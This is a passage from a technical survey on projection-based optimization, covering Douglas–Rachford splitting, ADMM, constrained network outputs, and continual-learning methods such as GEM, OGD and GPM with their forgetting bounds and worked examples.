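ADMM is a special case of Douglas–Rachford splitting, an older method from numerical analysis. For two sets A and B, with projections P_A and P_B, Douglas–Rachford keeps a point s and repeats

z = P_A(s), t = P_B(2z − s), s ← s + t − z.

The point 2z − s is the reflection of s through z. On two lines that cross at an angle θ, each iteration turns s by θ and multiplies its distance from the crossing by cos θ. Alternating projection multiplies that distance by cos²θ per cycle, so it needs about half as many cycles in this case.

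On nonconvex sets, the running total can help. In the earlier example where alternating projection got stuck, A is the horizontal axis and B contains only (0, 1) and (5, 0). Starting from s = (0, 0), Douglas–Rachford also begins with z = (0, 0) and t = (0, 1), but s rises by 1 at each step. Once s passes (0, 12), its mirror image across A is closer to (5, 0) than to (0, 1), and the method jumps to (5, 0), the common point. If B did not contain that point, s would rise forever, so a growing multiplier alone isn't enough to tell whether the method is temporarily stuck or the constraints really conflict.

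Li and Pong (2014), in *Douglas-Rachford splitting for nonconvex optimization with application to nonconvex feasibility problems*, found that their version of Douglas-Rachford splitting usually gave better sparse solutions of linear systems than alternating projection, and in fewer iterations. Their theory covers a convex set paired with a closed set that need not be convex. Under the theory's conditions, the points the method approaches are stationary for the distance between the sets, so they may not lie in both sets.

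ADMM can also fail to converge. Suppose f(x) = ½x² and the only allowed values are −1 and 1, which are equally good. Starting from z = 1 and u = 0, ADMM with ρ = 1 keeps z at 1. With ρ = 0.5, z switches between 1 and −1 at every iteration from the second onward. Boyd and colleagues treat nonconvex ADMM as a local search method that may not converge and whose answer can depend on the starting point and ρ.

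According to *On Convergence of Heuristics Based on Douglas-Rachford Splitting and ADMM* (2018), Douglas-Rachford splitting and ADMM are no longer equivalent when one minimizes a convex function over a nonconvex set. In *Douglas-Rachford splitting and ADMM for nonconvex optimization*, Themelis and Patrinos (2017) establish a different equivalence that does not rely on convexity and use it to prove convergence for certain structured nonconvex problems.

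ADMM and Dykstra's algorithm can reach different points when applied to the same two convex sets, although Boyd and colleagues write that ADMM is exactly Dykstra's algorithm in this case. In the earlier half-plane example, starting from (2, 2), ADMM stops at (1, −1), whereas Dykstra's algorithm converges to the nearest common point, (0, 0). *Dykstra's Algorithm, ADMM, and Coordinate Descent* (Tibshirani, 2017) shows that a form of ADMM matches Dykstra's algorithm when there are two sets and one is a linear subspace. If the function being minimized also includes the squared distance from the starting point, ADMM and Douglas–Rachford find the nearest common point in general.

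### When the constraint is a formula

These methods work best when the constraint has an explicit formula. For instance, a network that controls a vehicle may have to keep the vehicle's acceleration within fixed limits. One can then project the network's output, rather than its weights, for every new input. The guarantee doesn't depend on a protected sample, because the formula also applies to inputs the network has never seen.

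*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) attaches such a projection to the end of a network to enforce convex constraints. It introduces extra variables that split the constraints into a flat set, defined by equations, and a simpler set such as a box. Douglas–Rachford then finds the allowed output nearest to the network's raw output. Every iteration gives a point on the flat set, so equality constraints hold after any number of steps, while inequalities hold only in the limit. In a test where the network steered a point toward a target outside the permitted square, all 1,000 test cases met the constraints to within 0.001, and the objective value was on average about 0.02 percent above the best possible. The same network with a fixed penalty instead either violated the constraints or followed worse paths, depending on the penalty's size.

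For nonlinear constraints, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann replace the constraint with its linear approximation at the current output, project the output onto that approximation, and repeat until the violation is below a chosen tolerance. If the constraint is linear in the output, one step satisfies it exactly. Otherwise, the guarantee holds only if the raw output is already close enough to the constraint set. In the experiment with two linked outputs, the largest violation was 0.00 percent, compared with 7.77 percent for the fixed penalty. The prediction error fell to 0.06 percent, and the projections added about 6 milliseconds per 1,000 inputs.

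Training through many projection steps takes a lot of memory and time. In *Only Project Once*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) use a single step during training and do not compute gradients through it. They raise each constraint's penalty if the violation left after this step exceeds a tolerance, and lower it otherwise. The penalty responds to violations as a multiplier does, but only to those that remain after projection. The network thus learns to produce outputs that are easy to correct by projection, and up to ten projection steps remove the remaining violation when the network is in use.

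The evidence for the method is experimental. On a power-grid problem with 576 constraints, it trained in 3 hours 50 minutes, about 2.5 times faster than DC3, an earlier method that trains through repeated repairs. The new method's largest constraint violation was 0.0015, compared with 0.0053 for DC3. An augmented Lagrangian baseline trained in 78 seconds, but none of its outputs satisfied all the constraints, even with projection steps added afterwards. On a synthetic problem where the best possible loss was 0, adding projections only after training satisfied the constraints but left a loss of 19.47, compared with 0.00 for the new method.

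Aebersold and colleagues note that all such repairs are only as good as the function that evaluates the constraint. If that function is wrong, the outputs satisfy the wrong constraint. The function is often an exact equation for physical limits, but no equation determines whether a language model's answer is harmful, so that constraint has to be estimated from data.

An error in the estimate matters because the best allowed point usually lies on the boundary of the constraint set. Suppose the true limit in the two-weight example is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, but the limit estimated from a protected sample is 2.2. ADMM then converges to (1.65, 0.55), where the sum of the weights exceeds the true limit by 0.2.

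## Training on one task after another as repeated projection

Ordinary training can act as a projection even without an added constraint. If a linear model has more weights than it needs to fit each task, training it on a task moves the weights to the nearest values that fit that task. Training on several tasks in turn is then alternating projection, whose theory predicts how much the model forgets. The training in this section does nothing to protect earlier tasks, so it is a baseline for the methods in the next section.

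### Each task is a projection

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a model with weights w whose output for an input x is x·w. Task t has a matrix X_t, whose rows are the inputs, and a list y_t of desired outputs. The model is overparameterized in the sense that each task's inputs span fewer directions than there are weights. Infinitely many weight settings therefore fit the task exactly, and they form a flat set. Training on task t starts from w_{t−1}, the weights from the previous task, and runs gradient descent on the squared error until it reaches zero.

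Every gradient is a combination of the task's inputs, so training moves the weights only along those inputs. These directions are perpendicular to the set of weights that fit the task, because moving within that set doesn't change the outputs. Training therefore ends at the point of the set nearest to where it began:

w_t = w_{t−1} + X_t⁺(y_t − X_t w_{t−1}).

Now assume joint realizability, so that some w* fits every task. If several weight settings do, let w* be the one nearest to the starting weights. Replacing y_t with X_t w* and subtracting w* from both sides gives

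w_t − w* = P_t(w_{t−1} − w*), with P_t = I − X_t⁺X_t.

This is the null-space projection from the first section, but it uses the inputs of the new task. It removes the part of the remaining error that shows up on the new task and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula has no term for the earlier tasks.

For example, let task 1 require an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and task 2 an output of 2 for the input (1, 1). Only w* = (1, 1) satisfies both. Starting from (0, 0), training on task 1 gives (1, 0), and training on task 2 then gives (1.5, 0.5). The first output has risen from 1 to 1.5, so the model has partly forgotten task 1. A second pass through both tasks gives (1, 0.5) and then (1.25, 0.75). Each pass halves the error on task 1.

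When each task has a single example, as here, the update is

w_t = w_{t−1} + ((y − x·w_{t−1})/‖x‖²) x.

This is a step of the Kaczmarz method, which dates from 1937. It is also a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on one example or small batch at a time. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that the two methods are the same when the SGD step size is 1/‖x‖² and both choose examples the same way.

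Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, extend the equivalence to tasks with many examples. For each task, they define a loss equal to half the squared distance from the current weights to the set of weights that fit the task. Training to completion on a task is then equivalent to one SGD step of size 1 on this loss. Any bound on SGD's error after k steps therefore also limits forgetting after k tasks.

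### Two tasks at an angle

Forgetting here is the average squared error of the current weights on the tasks seen so far. If the inputs are scaled so that no task's input matrix X_t stretches a vector, the squared error on a task is at most the squared distance from the current weights to the set of weights that fit the task. The two are equal for a task with a single input of length 1.

Suppose two such tasks have lines as their solution sets, and the lines cross at w* at an angle θ. After training on task 1, the weights lie on its line, say at distance 1 from w*. Training on task 2 moves them to its line, at distance cos θ from w*. Their distance from the first line is now cos θ sin θ, so the squared error on task 1 is (cos θ sin θ)². Each later projection multiplies the distance to w* by cos θ again, and after n passes through both tasks the squared error on task 1 is

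(cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²θ.

| Angle | Squared error on task 1 after 1 cycle | After 10 cycles | After 100 cycles | Squared distance to w* after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.00000095 | below 10⁻⁵⁹ | below 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 20° | 0.10 | 0.011 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5° | 0.0075 | 0.0066 | 0.0017 | 0.22 |
| 1° | 0.00030 | 0.00030 | 0.00029 | 0.94 |

At 45 degrees, the model forgets a lot after one cycle but recovers quickly. At 5 degrees, it forgets little, and nine more cycles barely reduce the forgetting. At 1 degree, the error on task 1 stays tiny throughout, even though the weights are still almost as far from w* after 100 cycles as they were at the start.

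The most harmful angle therefore shrinks as training repeats the tasks, from 45 degrees after one cycle to about 13 degrees after ten and about 4 degrees after 100. The squared error at these angles falls from 0.25 to 0.019 to 0.0018. Evron and colleagues prove that for two tasks of any size, the worst-case forgetting after k rounds of training is approximately 1/(2e(k − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718 and a round means training on one task. The formula averages the error over both tasks, and the one trained last has no error.

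The model forgets nothing when the angle between two tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. At 0 degrees the tasks have the same solution line, and at 90 degrees training on one task doesn't change the output for the other. Tasks with many examples have several angles between them, and all must be 0 or 90 degrees to rule out forgetting for every choice of labels. Evron and colleagues relate this to experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that neural networks forget little when two tasks are either very similar or very different.

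### Why forgetting can vanish before the distance does

No bound on the distance to w* can hold for all pairs of tasks, because the Friedrichs angle can be as small as one likes. Forgetting has such a bound, because each projection lowers the squared distance to a common point by at least the square of its length. For flat sets, Pythagoras' theorem turns this inequality into an equation:

‖w_{t−1} − w*‖² − ‖w_t − w*‖² = (distance from w_{t−1} to the set of task t)².

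If the weights approach w* very slowly, they were already close to fitting each new task.

The decreases in squared distance to w* can't add up to more than ‖w₀ − w*‖², where w₀ is the starting weights. When training alternates between two tasks, each decrease after the first round is no larger than the one before. After k rounds, the squared distance to the other task's set is therefore at most ‖w₀ − w*‖²/k, whatever the angle between the two tasks' sets.

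With more than two tasks in a fixed cycle, the argument must also bound the distance from the weights at the start of a cycle to each task's set. The first m rounds of the cycle take the weights to the set of task m, so the distance from the starting weights to that set is at most the total length of those m moves. The square of that distance is at most m times the sum of the moves' squared lengths, and this sum is the amount by which the squared distance to w* falls over the m rounds. If a cycle makes little progress toward w*, the weights it started from therefore nearly fit every task in it.

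This reasoning depends on the model seeing the old tasks again. Suppose instead that it learns 91 tasks once each, and that their solution lines all pass through w*, each turned one degree from the one before. If the weights are 1 unit from w* after the first task, every later task moves them by less than 0.018, but these moves add up. After the last task, the weights are 0.986 from w* on a line perpendicular to the first one, and the squared error on the first task is 0.973.

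The average over all 91 tasks is lower, because the later tasks' lines are close to the final weights. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which most tasks lie near the first one. As the number of tasks grows, the average approaches 1, the largest possible value in their setting. They call forgetting catastrophic when its worst-case value does not go to zero. It is catastrophic if the tasks can come in any order, but not if a fixed number of tasks repeats in a cycle or the order is random.

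### How fast forgetting falls

Random order helps because it makes a sequence like the turning lines very unlikely. In a simulation with 128 one-example tasks chosen to be hard for a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues found less forgetting under random order. Evron and colleagues later proved that repetition isn't necessary. If the model sees each of T jointly realizable tasks once in random order, expected forgetting is at most of order 1/T^(1/4).

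Strohmer and Vershynin showed in 2009 that the Kaczmarz method converges to the solution at a linear rate when it chooses equations at random. Their rate depends on the condition number of the system, which compares the directions that the equations determine most and least strongly. When two solution lines are nearly parallel, this number is very large and the bound is almost useless. Most work on the method has bounded the distance to the solution, often through the condition number, but some recent work bounds the error on the equations instead. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) does this for the original version, which goes through the equations in a fixed order.

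The table lists worst-case bounds on forgetting after k rounds of training, in units of the squared distance from the starting weights to w*. Most leave out constant factors. Here d is the number of weights, and r is the number of independent directions in a task's inputs (the largest across tasks for cycles, the average for random order). Evron and colleagues report the result of Kong and colleagues. Dereziński and Dong's two 2026 papers are *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (April) and *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (June). The April paper credits Attia and colleagues with the rate it improves on. The last row comes from Schliserman and Koren's *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026).

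| Order of tasks | Worst-case bound | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of T tasks | the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k) | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Cycle of T tasks | T³/k | Kong and colleagues, 2023 |
| Random | 9(d − r)/k | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Random | 1/k^(1/4) | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random | 1/k^(1/2) | Attia and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random | 1/k^(3/4) | Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 |
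| Random | 1/k | Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 |
| Random, any convex sets | log²(k)/k | Schliserman and Koren, October 2026 |

The random-order bound from 2022 already falls as 1/k, but it grows with the size of the model. For a model with seven billion weights, it gives no information until k is in the billions. The later bounds for random order don't depend on the number of weights. If their constants were all 1, bringing forgetting below 0.01 would take 100 million rounds at the rate k^(−1/4), 10,000 at k^(−1/2), 464 at k^(−3/4) and 100 at 1/k. No rate faster than 1/k is possible, because two tasks are enough to give a lower bound of order 1/k.

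These results were difficult to prove because they concern the last weights. The decreases in squared distance add up to at most the starting value, so their average over k rounds is at most 1/k of it. Weights picked at random from the run, and the average of the weights over the run, therefore have an expected squared error of order 1/k on a newly drawn task. But developers normally keep the final weights, and with more than two tasks a decrease can be larger than the one before it, so the last decrease can exceed the average.

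Dereziński and Dong get around this by comparing a run of k + 1 random tasks with the same run after deleting one task. Because the tasks are drawn independently, the shortened run is statistically the same as a run of k tasks. The expected fall in squared distance between k and k + 1 rounds therefore equals the average effect of deleting each of the k + 1 tasks separately. These effects add up to at most three times the starting squared distance, so the expected fall is at most 3/(k + 1) of that starting value. By Pythagoras, the expected fall also equals the expected squared distance to the next task's set. ChatGPT Pro produced the proof after Gemini Deep Think had suggested the central inequality but supported it with a theorem that does not exist.

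Schliserman and Koren give a simpler proof and explicit constants for bounds on forgetting, which they define using half the squared distance to a task's set. For linear regression tasks in random order, expected forgetting after k rounds is at most 10‖w₀ − w*‖²/k. For general convex sets, their bound is 129‖w₀ − w*‖² log²(ek)/k. The distance to any task's set never exceeds ‖w₀ − w*‖, so forgetting is always at most half of ‖w₀ − w*‖². The regression bound improves on this after 20 rounds, but the general bound does so only after about 34,000, so it is mainly a result about the long run. Schliserman and Koren leave open whether the logarithms are necessary.

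All the bounds in the table assume joint realizability, so they don't cover tasks that contradict each other. They also assume that training on each task continues until the error is zero, and that the model is linear in its weights. Very wide neural networks can come close to this linearity if their weights move little during training, which is called the neural tangent kernel regime. The bounds apply only to error on the training examples, so they don't cover new examples of an old task.

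### Classification and weak regularization

A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right. For an example with input x and label y, which is 1 or −1, we can require y(x·w) ≥ 1. The weight vectors w that satisfy this for one example form a half-space. Those that satisfy it for every example in a task form the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex.

Training alone does not project onto this set, because the usual classification losses never reach zero and keep falling as the weights grow. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a regularizer, (λ/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖², which penalizes moving away from the weights that the previous task left. As λ goes to zero, the weights grow roughly in proportion to ln(1/λ). For almost all datasets that a linear model can classify correctly, the weights divided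 by ln(1/λ) approach a sequence of projections. Each projection goes from the previous point to the nearest point that satisfies all the half-spaces of the new task. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any output, so the rescaled model classifies every input as before.

Because the sets are convex, learning a new task never takes the rescaled weights farther from the weights that solve all tasks. If the tasks recur in a cycle or at random, the weights converge to a joint solution at a linear rate. As in regression, an endless sequence of new tasks can still keep them far from any joint solution. Evron and colleagues also found that training without a regularizer and stopping early does not lead to the same solutions. Early stopping is common in practice, so these convergence results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

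### Deep networks can miss a solution that exists

*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends the projection result to networks whose output is not linear in the weights. The extension requires the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by any positive number c multiplies the output by cʳ for some fixed r. A fully connected network with L layers and no bias terms is homogeneous with r = L if it uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

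Each task's constraint set again contains the weights for which y times the output is at least 1 on every example. As the regularization goes to zero, the rescaled weights after each task approach a nearest point in this set. The theorem assumes that training finds the best weights for each regularized problem, which gradient descent on a deep network may not do.

These sets are generally not convex, so a point can have several projections. In one of their examples, a model with two weights and a single input of 2 has the output max(0, 2w₁) + max(0, 2w₂), which must be at least 1. The nearest points to (−1, −1) that meet this requirement are (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5), which are equally far from it. A tiny change in the starting weights can therefore determine which one training reaches, even though the two are more than 2 apart. This can't happen with convex sets, because projection onto a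 convex set is non-expansive, meaning it never moves two points farther apart.

A more serious failure needs only two tasks and four weights. The model takes inputs (x₁, x₂) and computes

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

Each task has one example with the label 1. The inputs are close to (1/9, 1) for task 1 and (1/9, −1) for task 2. The exact inputs include a small shift, which the numbers below ignore. Setting u₁ = 3 and the other weights to zero gives an output of 1 on both tasks, so a joint solution exists.

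Training starts with all weights at zero. It fits task 1 by raising u₂ to 1, a much shorter move than raising u₁ to 3, which would have the same effect. For task 2, u₂² − v₂² must equal −1, and the nearest solution lowers u₂ to 0.5 and raises v₂ to 1.12. The output on task 1 is now −1, which is the wrong class. Training on task 1 again gives u₂ = 1.22 and v₂ = 0.70, and the output on task 2 becomes −1.

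This continues forever, with the model misclassifying the previous task after every round. u₁ stays at zero because changing u₂ and v₂ always requires a smaller move. Schliserman and colleagues prove that the weights remain at least a distance of 2 from every joint solution. They also show that the failure occurs for a range of inputs and for any order of the two tasks, and that similar examples exist for nonzero starting weights.

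A linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) trained on the same two inputs would not get stuck. Its constraint sets are half-planes whose boundaries cross at (9, 0) at an angle of about 13 degrees. Alternating training would converge to that point, cutting the remaining distance to it by about 5 percent per cycle.

### Convergence from a nearby start

Schliserman and colleagues also prove that the weights do converge if they start close enough to a joint solution Θ*. The theorem assumes that the output changes by at most G times any change in the weights, and that its curvature is at most β. For networks with more than one layer, these bounds can hold only in a bounded region, because the output grows faster than the weights do.

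With M tasks, the starting weights must lie within a distance

δ = εr/(β‖Θ*‖)

of Θ*, where ε is the solution of

1/(1 − ε)^(M−1) = 1 + r²/(2(M − 1)G²‖Θ*‖²).

If the tasks come in random order, the expected distance to the set of joint solutions after k rounds is then at most

exp(−(k/M) · r²/(4G²‖Θ*‖²))

times the initial distance. For a fixed cycle, M² replaces M. For linear models, these rates agree with those that Evron and colleagues had found for linear classification, where they hold from any starting point.

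The starting condition is strict. Homogeneity implies that r is at most G‖Θ*‖ and that r(r − 1) is at most β‖Θ*‖². For a network with r = 2, δ is therefore at most ε‖Θ*‖. In the most favorable case with two tasks, ε is one third. If r is a tenth of G‖Θ*‖, the guarantee requires the starting weights to be within 0.5 percent of ‖Θ*‖ from Θ*, and the guaranteed distance halves about every 555 rounds. With ten tasks, the permitted distance shrinks to 0.006 percent, and halving takes about 2,800 rounds. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network may converge from farther away or faster.

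The guarantee weakens with depth. Each additional layer raises r by one, but G typically grows exponentially with the number of layers. For instance, if every layer doubled G and ‖Θ*‖ stayed the same, going from two layers to ten would reduce r/G from 0.5 to about 0.01 and make the guaranteed rate about 2,600 times slower. Schliserman and colleagues see this as a possible explanation for experiments by Guha and Lakshman in which deeper networks forgot more. The weaker upper bound is consistent with those experiments, but it does not by itself prove that deeper networks forget more.

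### Fine-tuning pretrained models

A pretrained model often performs reasonably well on a task before training on it. Schliserman and colleagues argue that such a model starts near a joint solution, so the local theorem could apply to fine-tuning it on one dataset after another. This would help explain why pretrained models can learn new tasks in sequence without losing everything they had learned.

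However, a low loss does not guarantee that the weights are close to a joint solution. If the input to a weight is 0.01, that weight can be 10 away from its correct value while the squared error is only 0.01. Checking the starting condition for a large language model requires knowing a joint solution, which is what the training is meant to find. Language models also contain normalization layers and attention, which generally make them non-homogeneous, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands.

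The local theorem also guarantees a small distance only after many rounds, and reaching it may require returning to the same tasks, whereas fine-tuning usually goes through each dataset once. In the unprotected LLaMA2 run from the first section, for example, training never returned to the safety examples. A single pass corresponds to one cycle in the linear theory, after which the squared error on the earlier task can be as high as 0.25 in the two-line example.

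The theory gives a reason to return to the safety data after fine-tuning. For jointly realizable linear tasks, each return moves the weights closer to a joint solution or leaves them unchanged, and the model fits the safety examples exactly if they come last. In experiments that Schliserman and colleagues cite, repeating tasks reduced forgetting in deep networks too, even without other protection. But their example with four weights shows that repetition can fail completely, so a developer would have to test the model on both tasks after each return.

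## Removing from each gradient what would disturb earlier tasks

In the first example of the previous section, training on task 2 raised the output for task 1's input, (1, 0), from the correct value of 1 to 1.5. If training instead removes the component along that input from every gradient, only the second weight can change. The weights then move from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which fits both tasks after a single pass.

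Several continual-learning methods remove from each gradient the part that would disturb earlier tasks. They differ in what they store about those tasks, which can be examples, gradients of the model's outputs, or the inputs to each layer.

### Stored examples

GEM keeps some examples from each earlier task. At every step it computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on the stored examples of each task i, and it allows a step direction d only if gᵢ·d ≤ 0 for every i. Each condition defines a half-space, and GEM replaces a forbidden direction with the nearest one in the intersection of these half-spaces. A-GEM computes a single gradient on a random batch of stored examples. This leaves one half-space, so the formula from the first section gives the nearest allowed direction.

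Averaging the gradients of old tasks can hide a conflict with one of them. If two old tasks have the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1), their average is (−0.5, 0.5). A-GEM accepts an update in the direction (1, −1) because its dot product with this average is negative (−1), but the update raises the loss on the first task. GEM changes the direction to (0, −1), which raises neither loss.

GEM and A-GEM need extra memory only for the stored examples, whatever the size of the model. The main overhead is computation, since at each step GEM needs an extra gradient for every earlier task, while A-GEM needs only one. Both methods let the losses on earlier tasks fall, so training on a later task can improve performance on an earlier one.

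### Stored output gradients

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced OGD, which stores gradients of the model's outputs instead of its losses. The loss gradient for an example is the output gradient multiplied by the error, so it nearly vanishes once the model fits the example. The output gradient still shows which weight changes would alter the output. For a classifier, OGD stores the gradient of the score for the correct class.

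After each task, OGD makes the stored gradients v₁, v₂, … perpendicular to one another. At each later step it replaces d with

d − Σ ((vᵢ·d)/‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ.

The dot product of this new direction with d equals the new direction's squared length. A small enough step along it therefore still lowers the new task's loss, unless the new direction is zero.

Each stored gradient has one entry for every weight in the model. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task for a network with about 90,000 weights, or about 18 million numbers per task. Storing 200 of the images instead would take about 157,000 numbers. For a language model with seven billion weights, 200 gradients would need as much memory as 200 copies of the model.

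### Stored layer inputs

Gradient projection memory (GPM) and null-space training protect each linear layer separately. A weight change perpendicular to all of a layer's old inputs leaves the layer's outputs on those inputs exactly the same, however large the change is, and so does the sum of many such changes.

The argument extends to a whole network if every layer has this protection and all other parameters, such as biases, stay fixed. The first layer's inputs are the data, so its outputs on the old examples do not change. The second layer's inputs therefore stay the same too, and so on up to the last layer.

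*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduces GPM, which passes a random sample of a task's examples through the network after training on that task and collects the inputs to each layer. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by their share of the inputs' total squared length. GPM stores the fewest directions that together carry a chosen share, such as 95 or 99 percent. With these directions as the columns of M, GPM removes the part of every later gradient G for that layer that lies along them, leaving G − MMᵀG. After the next task, GPM removes the part of the new inputs that M already covers and adds directions from the remainder to M.

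Null-space training stores the matrix XᵀX for each layer, where the rows of X are the layer's inputs, and adds up these matrices over the tasks. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, use the fact that the null space of the sum is the intersection of the tasks' null spaces. This holds because

vᵀ(ΣXᵢᵀXᵢ)v = Σ‖Xᵢv‖²,

which is zero only if every Xᵢv is zero. The method thus finds in one calculation the intersection that von Neumann's alternating projections approach step by step.

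For a layer with d inputs, null-space training stores d² numbers and GPM stores at most d², regardless of the number of tasks. Both need only a matrix multiplication per layer at each step.

An early benchmark shows how these differences affected a small network. Saha and colleagues trained the network on ten tasks in turn, each consisting of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Replay trains on stored and new examples together, and joint training uses the data from all tasks at once.

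| Method | Average accuracy after ten tasks | Average fall on earlier tasks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.6% | 14 points | 1,658 s |
| GEM | 83.4% | 15 points | 1,639 s |
| A-GEM | 83.6% | 14 points | 445 s |
| Replay | 87.2% | 11 points | 259 s |
| GPM | 93.9% | 3 points | 245 s |
| Joint training | 96.7% | – | – |

OGD used about 400 times as much memory as GPM. Replay did better than GEM and A-GEM with the same amount of memory, so a developer who can store old examples may get better results by training on them than by using them as constraints. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) added GEM's projection to replay in preregistered experiments and found no clear and consistent benefit.

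### Where the protection becomes approximate

GPM does not store input directions that carry little energy, but a layer's old outputs can depend heavily on them. Suppose a layer with weights (0, 1) receives the old inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), so that its outputs are 1 and −1. The direction (1, 0) carries 200/202 of the energy, or just over 99 percent. With a 99 percent threshold, GPM stores only this direction. Later training can then change the weights to (0, −1), which swaps the two outputs.

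An error in one layer also shifts the inputs to the next. The shifted inputs may lie partly outside the directions stored for that layer, so its outputs can change even if its own projection is exact. Peng, Liu and colleagues therefore write that their projection reduces interference but does not guarantee that the network's outputs on old inputs stay the same.

The optimizer can also undo the projection. Adam, the usual choice for large models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. In the first section, projecting a change for the protected input (1, 2) gave (2, −1), which leaves the output unchanged. Adam's first step would turn this into a multiple of (1, −1), which shifts the output by −1 times that multiple. The experiments with OGD and GPM used plain gradient descent, which doesn't have this problem.

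One remedy is to project after Adam has computed its step. Cheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning*, instead choose a few directions perpendicular to the stored ones, run Adam on the coordinates along those directions, and convert the result back into a weight change. The change stays perpendicular to the stored directions whatever Adam does to the coordinates.

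Curvature causes a further error in OGD. Suppose a model's output on an old example is w₁w₂, and both weights equal 1. The output gradient is (1, 1), so OGD allows movement along (1, −1). Moving to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the output to 1 − t², which is 0.99 for t = 0.1 but 0 for t = 1. Dividing the move into many small steps doesn't help, because OGD keeps using the gradient it stored at (1, 1). GEM and A-GEM recompute their gradients at the current weights, so smaller steps do reduce their error.

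### The null-forgetting theorem

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, work out when such projections prevent forgetting altogether. They assume that training on each task ends very close to a minimum of its loss, and that the weights found for different tasks all lie within a small distance of one another. Near a minimum the gradient is almost zero, so the rise in an old loss depends mainly on its curvature. Let Δ be the weight change during the new task, and let Hₒ be the matrix of second derivatives of old task o's loss at the end of its training. If earlier training caused no forgetting, the new task causes none exactly when

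Δᵀ(ΣHₒ)Δ = 0.

The weights may move only in directions in which the loss on every earlier task is flat. At weights that fit the old examples, the curvature of the loss comes from the gradients of the model's outputs, so a change perpendicular to all of these gradients meets the condition. This gives orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) its guarantee. The guarantee requires storing the gradient of every output for every old example, but in practice OGD stores only a small sample.

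The theorem also leaves out the higher-order terms of the loss. In the example with the output w₁w₂, let the old loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The curvature along (1, −1) is zero, so the theorem predicts no forgetting, but the true loss at (1 + t, 1 − t) is t⁴/2, which is 0.00005 for t = 0.1 and 0.5 for t = 1.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the assumption about distance on five tasks with rotated digits. With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary training ended at an average distance of 8.2 from the weights found for earlier tasks, and OGD forgot about as much as ordinary training. With a rate of 0.00001, the distance was 1.2, and OGD and GPM performed about equally well. GPM forgot little at either rate, as expected, since its protection doesn't depend on small steps. Their theorem for GPM drops both assumptions, but it requires ReLU activations and a loss whose curvature has no terms linking different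 layers. When the projection is exact in every layer, the layer-by-layer argument above gives the same result without these conditions.

If a network is linear in its weights, as very wide networks nearly are, its output gradients do not change during training. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD then keeps the outputs exactly the same on every training example whose gradient it has stored. They also found that OGD forgets more in practice when the network is not wide enough to be nearly linear.

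### The Ideal Continual Learner

The projection methods all restrict later training to weights that still fit the earlier tasks. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) describes a hypothetical learner that follows this rule perfectly. The learner starts with the set K₀ of all weight settings. For each task t, it keeps every setting in Kₜ₋₁ that minimizes the loss on task t, and these form Kₜ.

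Under joint realizability, this learner never forgets. Suppose Kₜ₋₁ contains exactly the settings best for all earlier tasks. At least one of them is also best for task t, so minimizing the new loss within Kₜ₋₁ leaves exactly the settings best for all t tasks.

The learner has to store the whole set of common minimizers or something equivalent, such as all the old data and losses. If it kept only some of them, it might discard the ones that a later task needs. In linear regression the whole set is easy to store, because one solution and a basis for the common null space determine it. In the opening example, K₁ contains all weights of the form (1, a), and task 2 reduces it to the single point (1, 1). Peng, Giampouras and Vidal show that OGD, applied to linear regression, converges to a minimizer of the new loss within Kₜ₋₁. GPM and null-space training do so approximately, depending on how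 accurately they store the projection.

If the tasks have no common minimizer, strict projection preserves the solution to the earlier task. Suppose task 1 requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and task 2 requires an output of 2 for the same input. The two sets of solutions are parallel lines, so the projected gradient is zero and the model keeps answering 1. Without projection, the model would always fit the latest task. Strict projection is therefore a poor choice when new training is meant to correct a mistake in the old behavior.

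### Running out of free directions

Every protected task leaves fewer directions for the next one. If a layer has 100 inputs, and the inputs of each task span 20 directions that no other task shares, the number of free directions falls by 20 with each task. After five tasks, none are left and the layer can't learn anything more.

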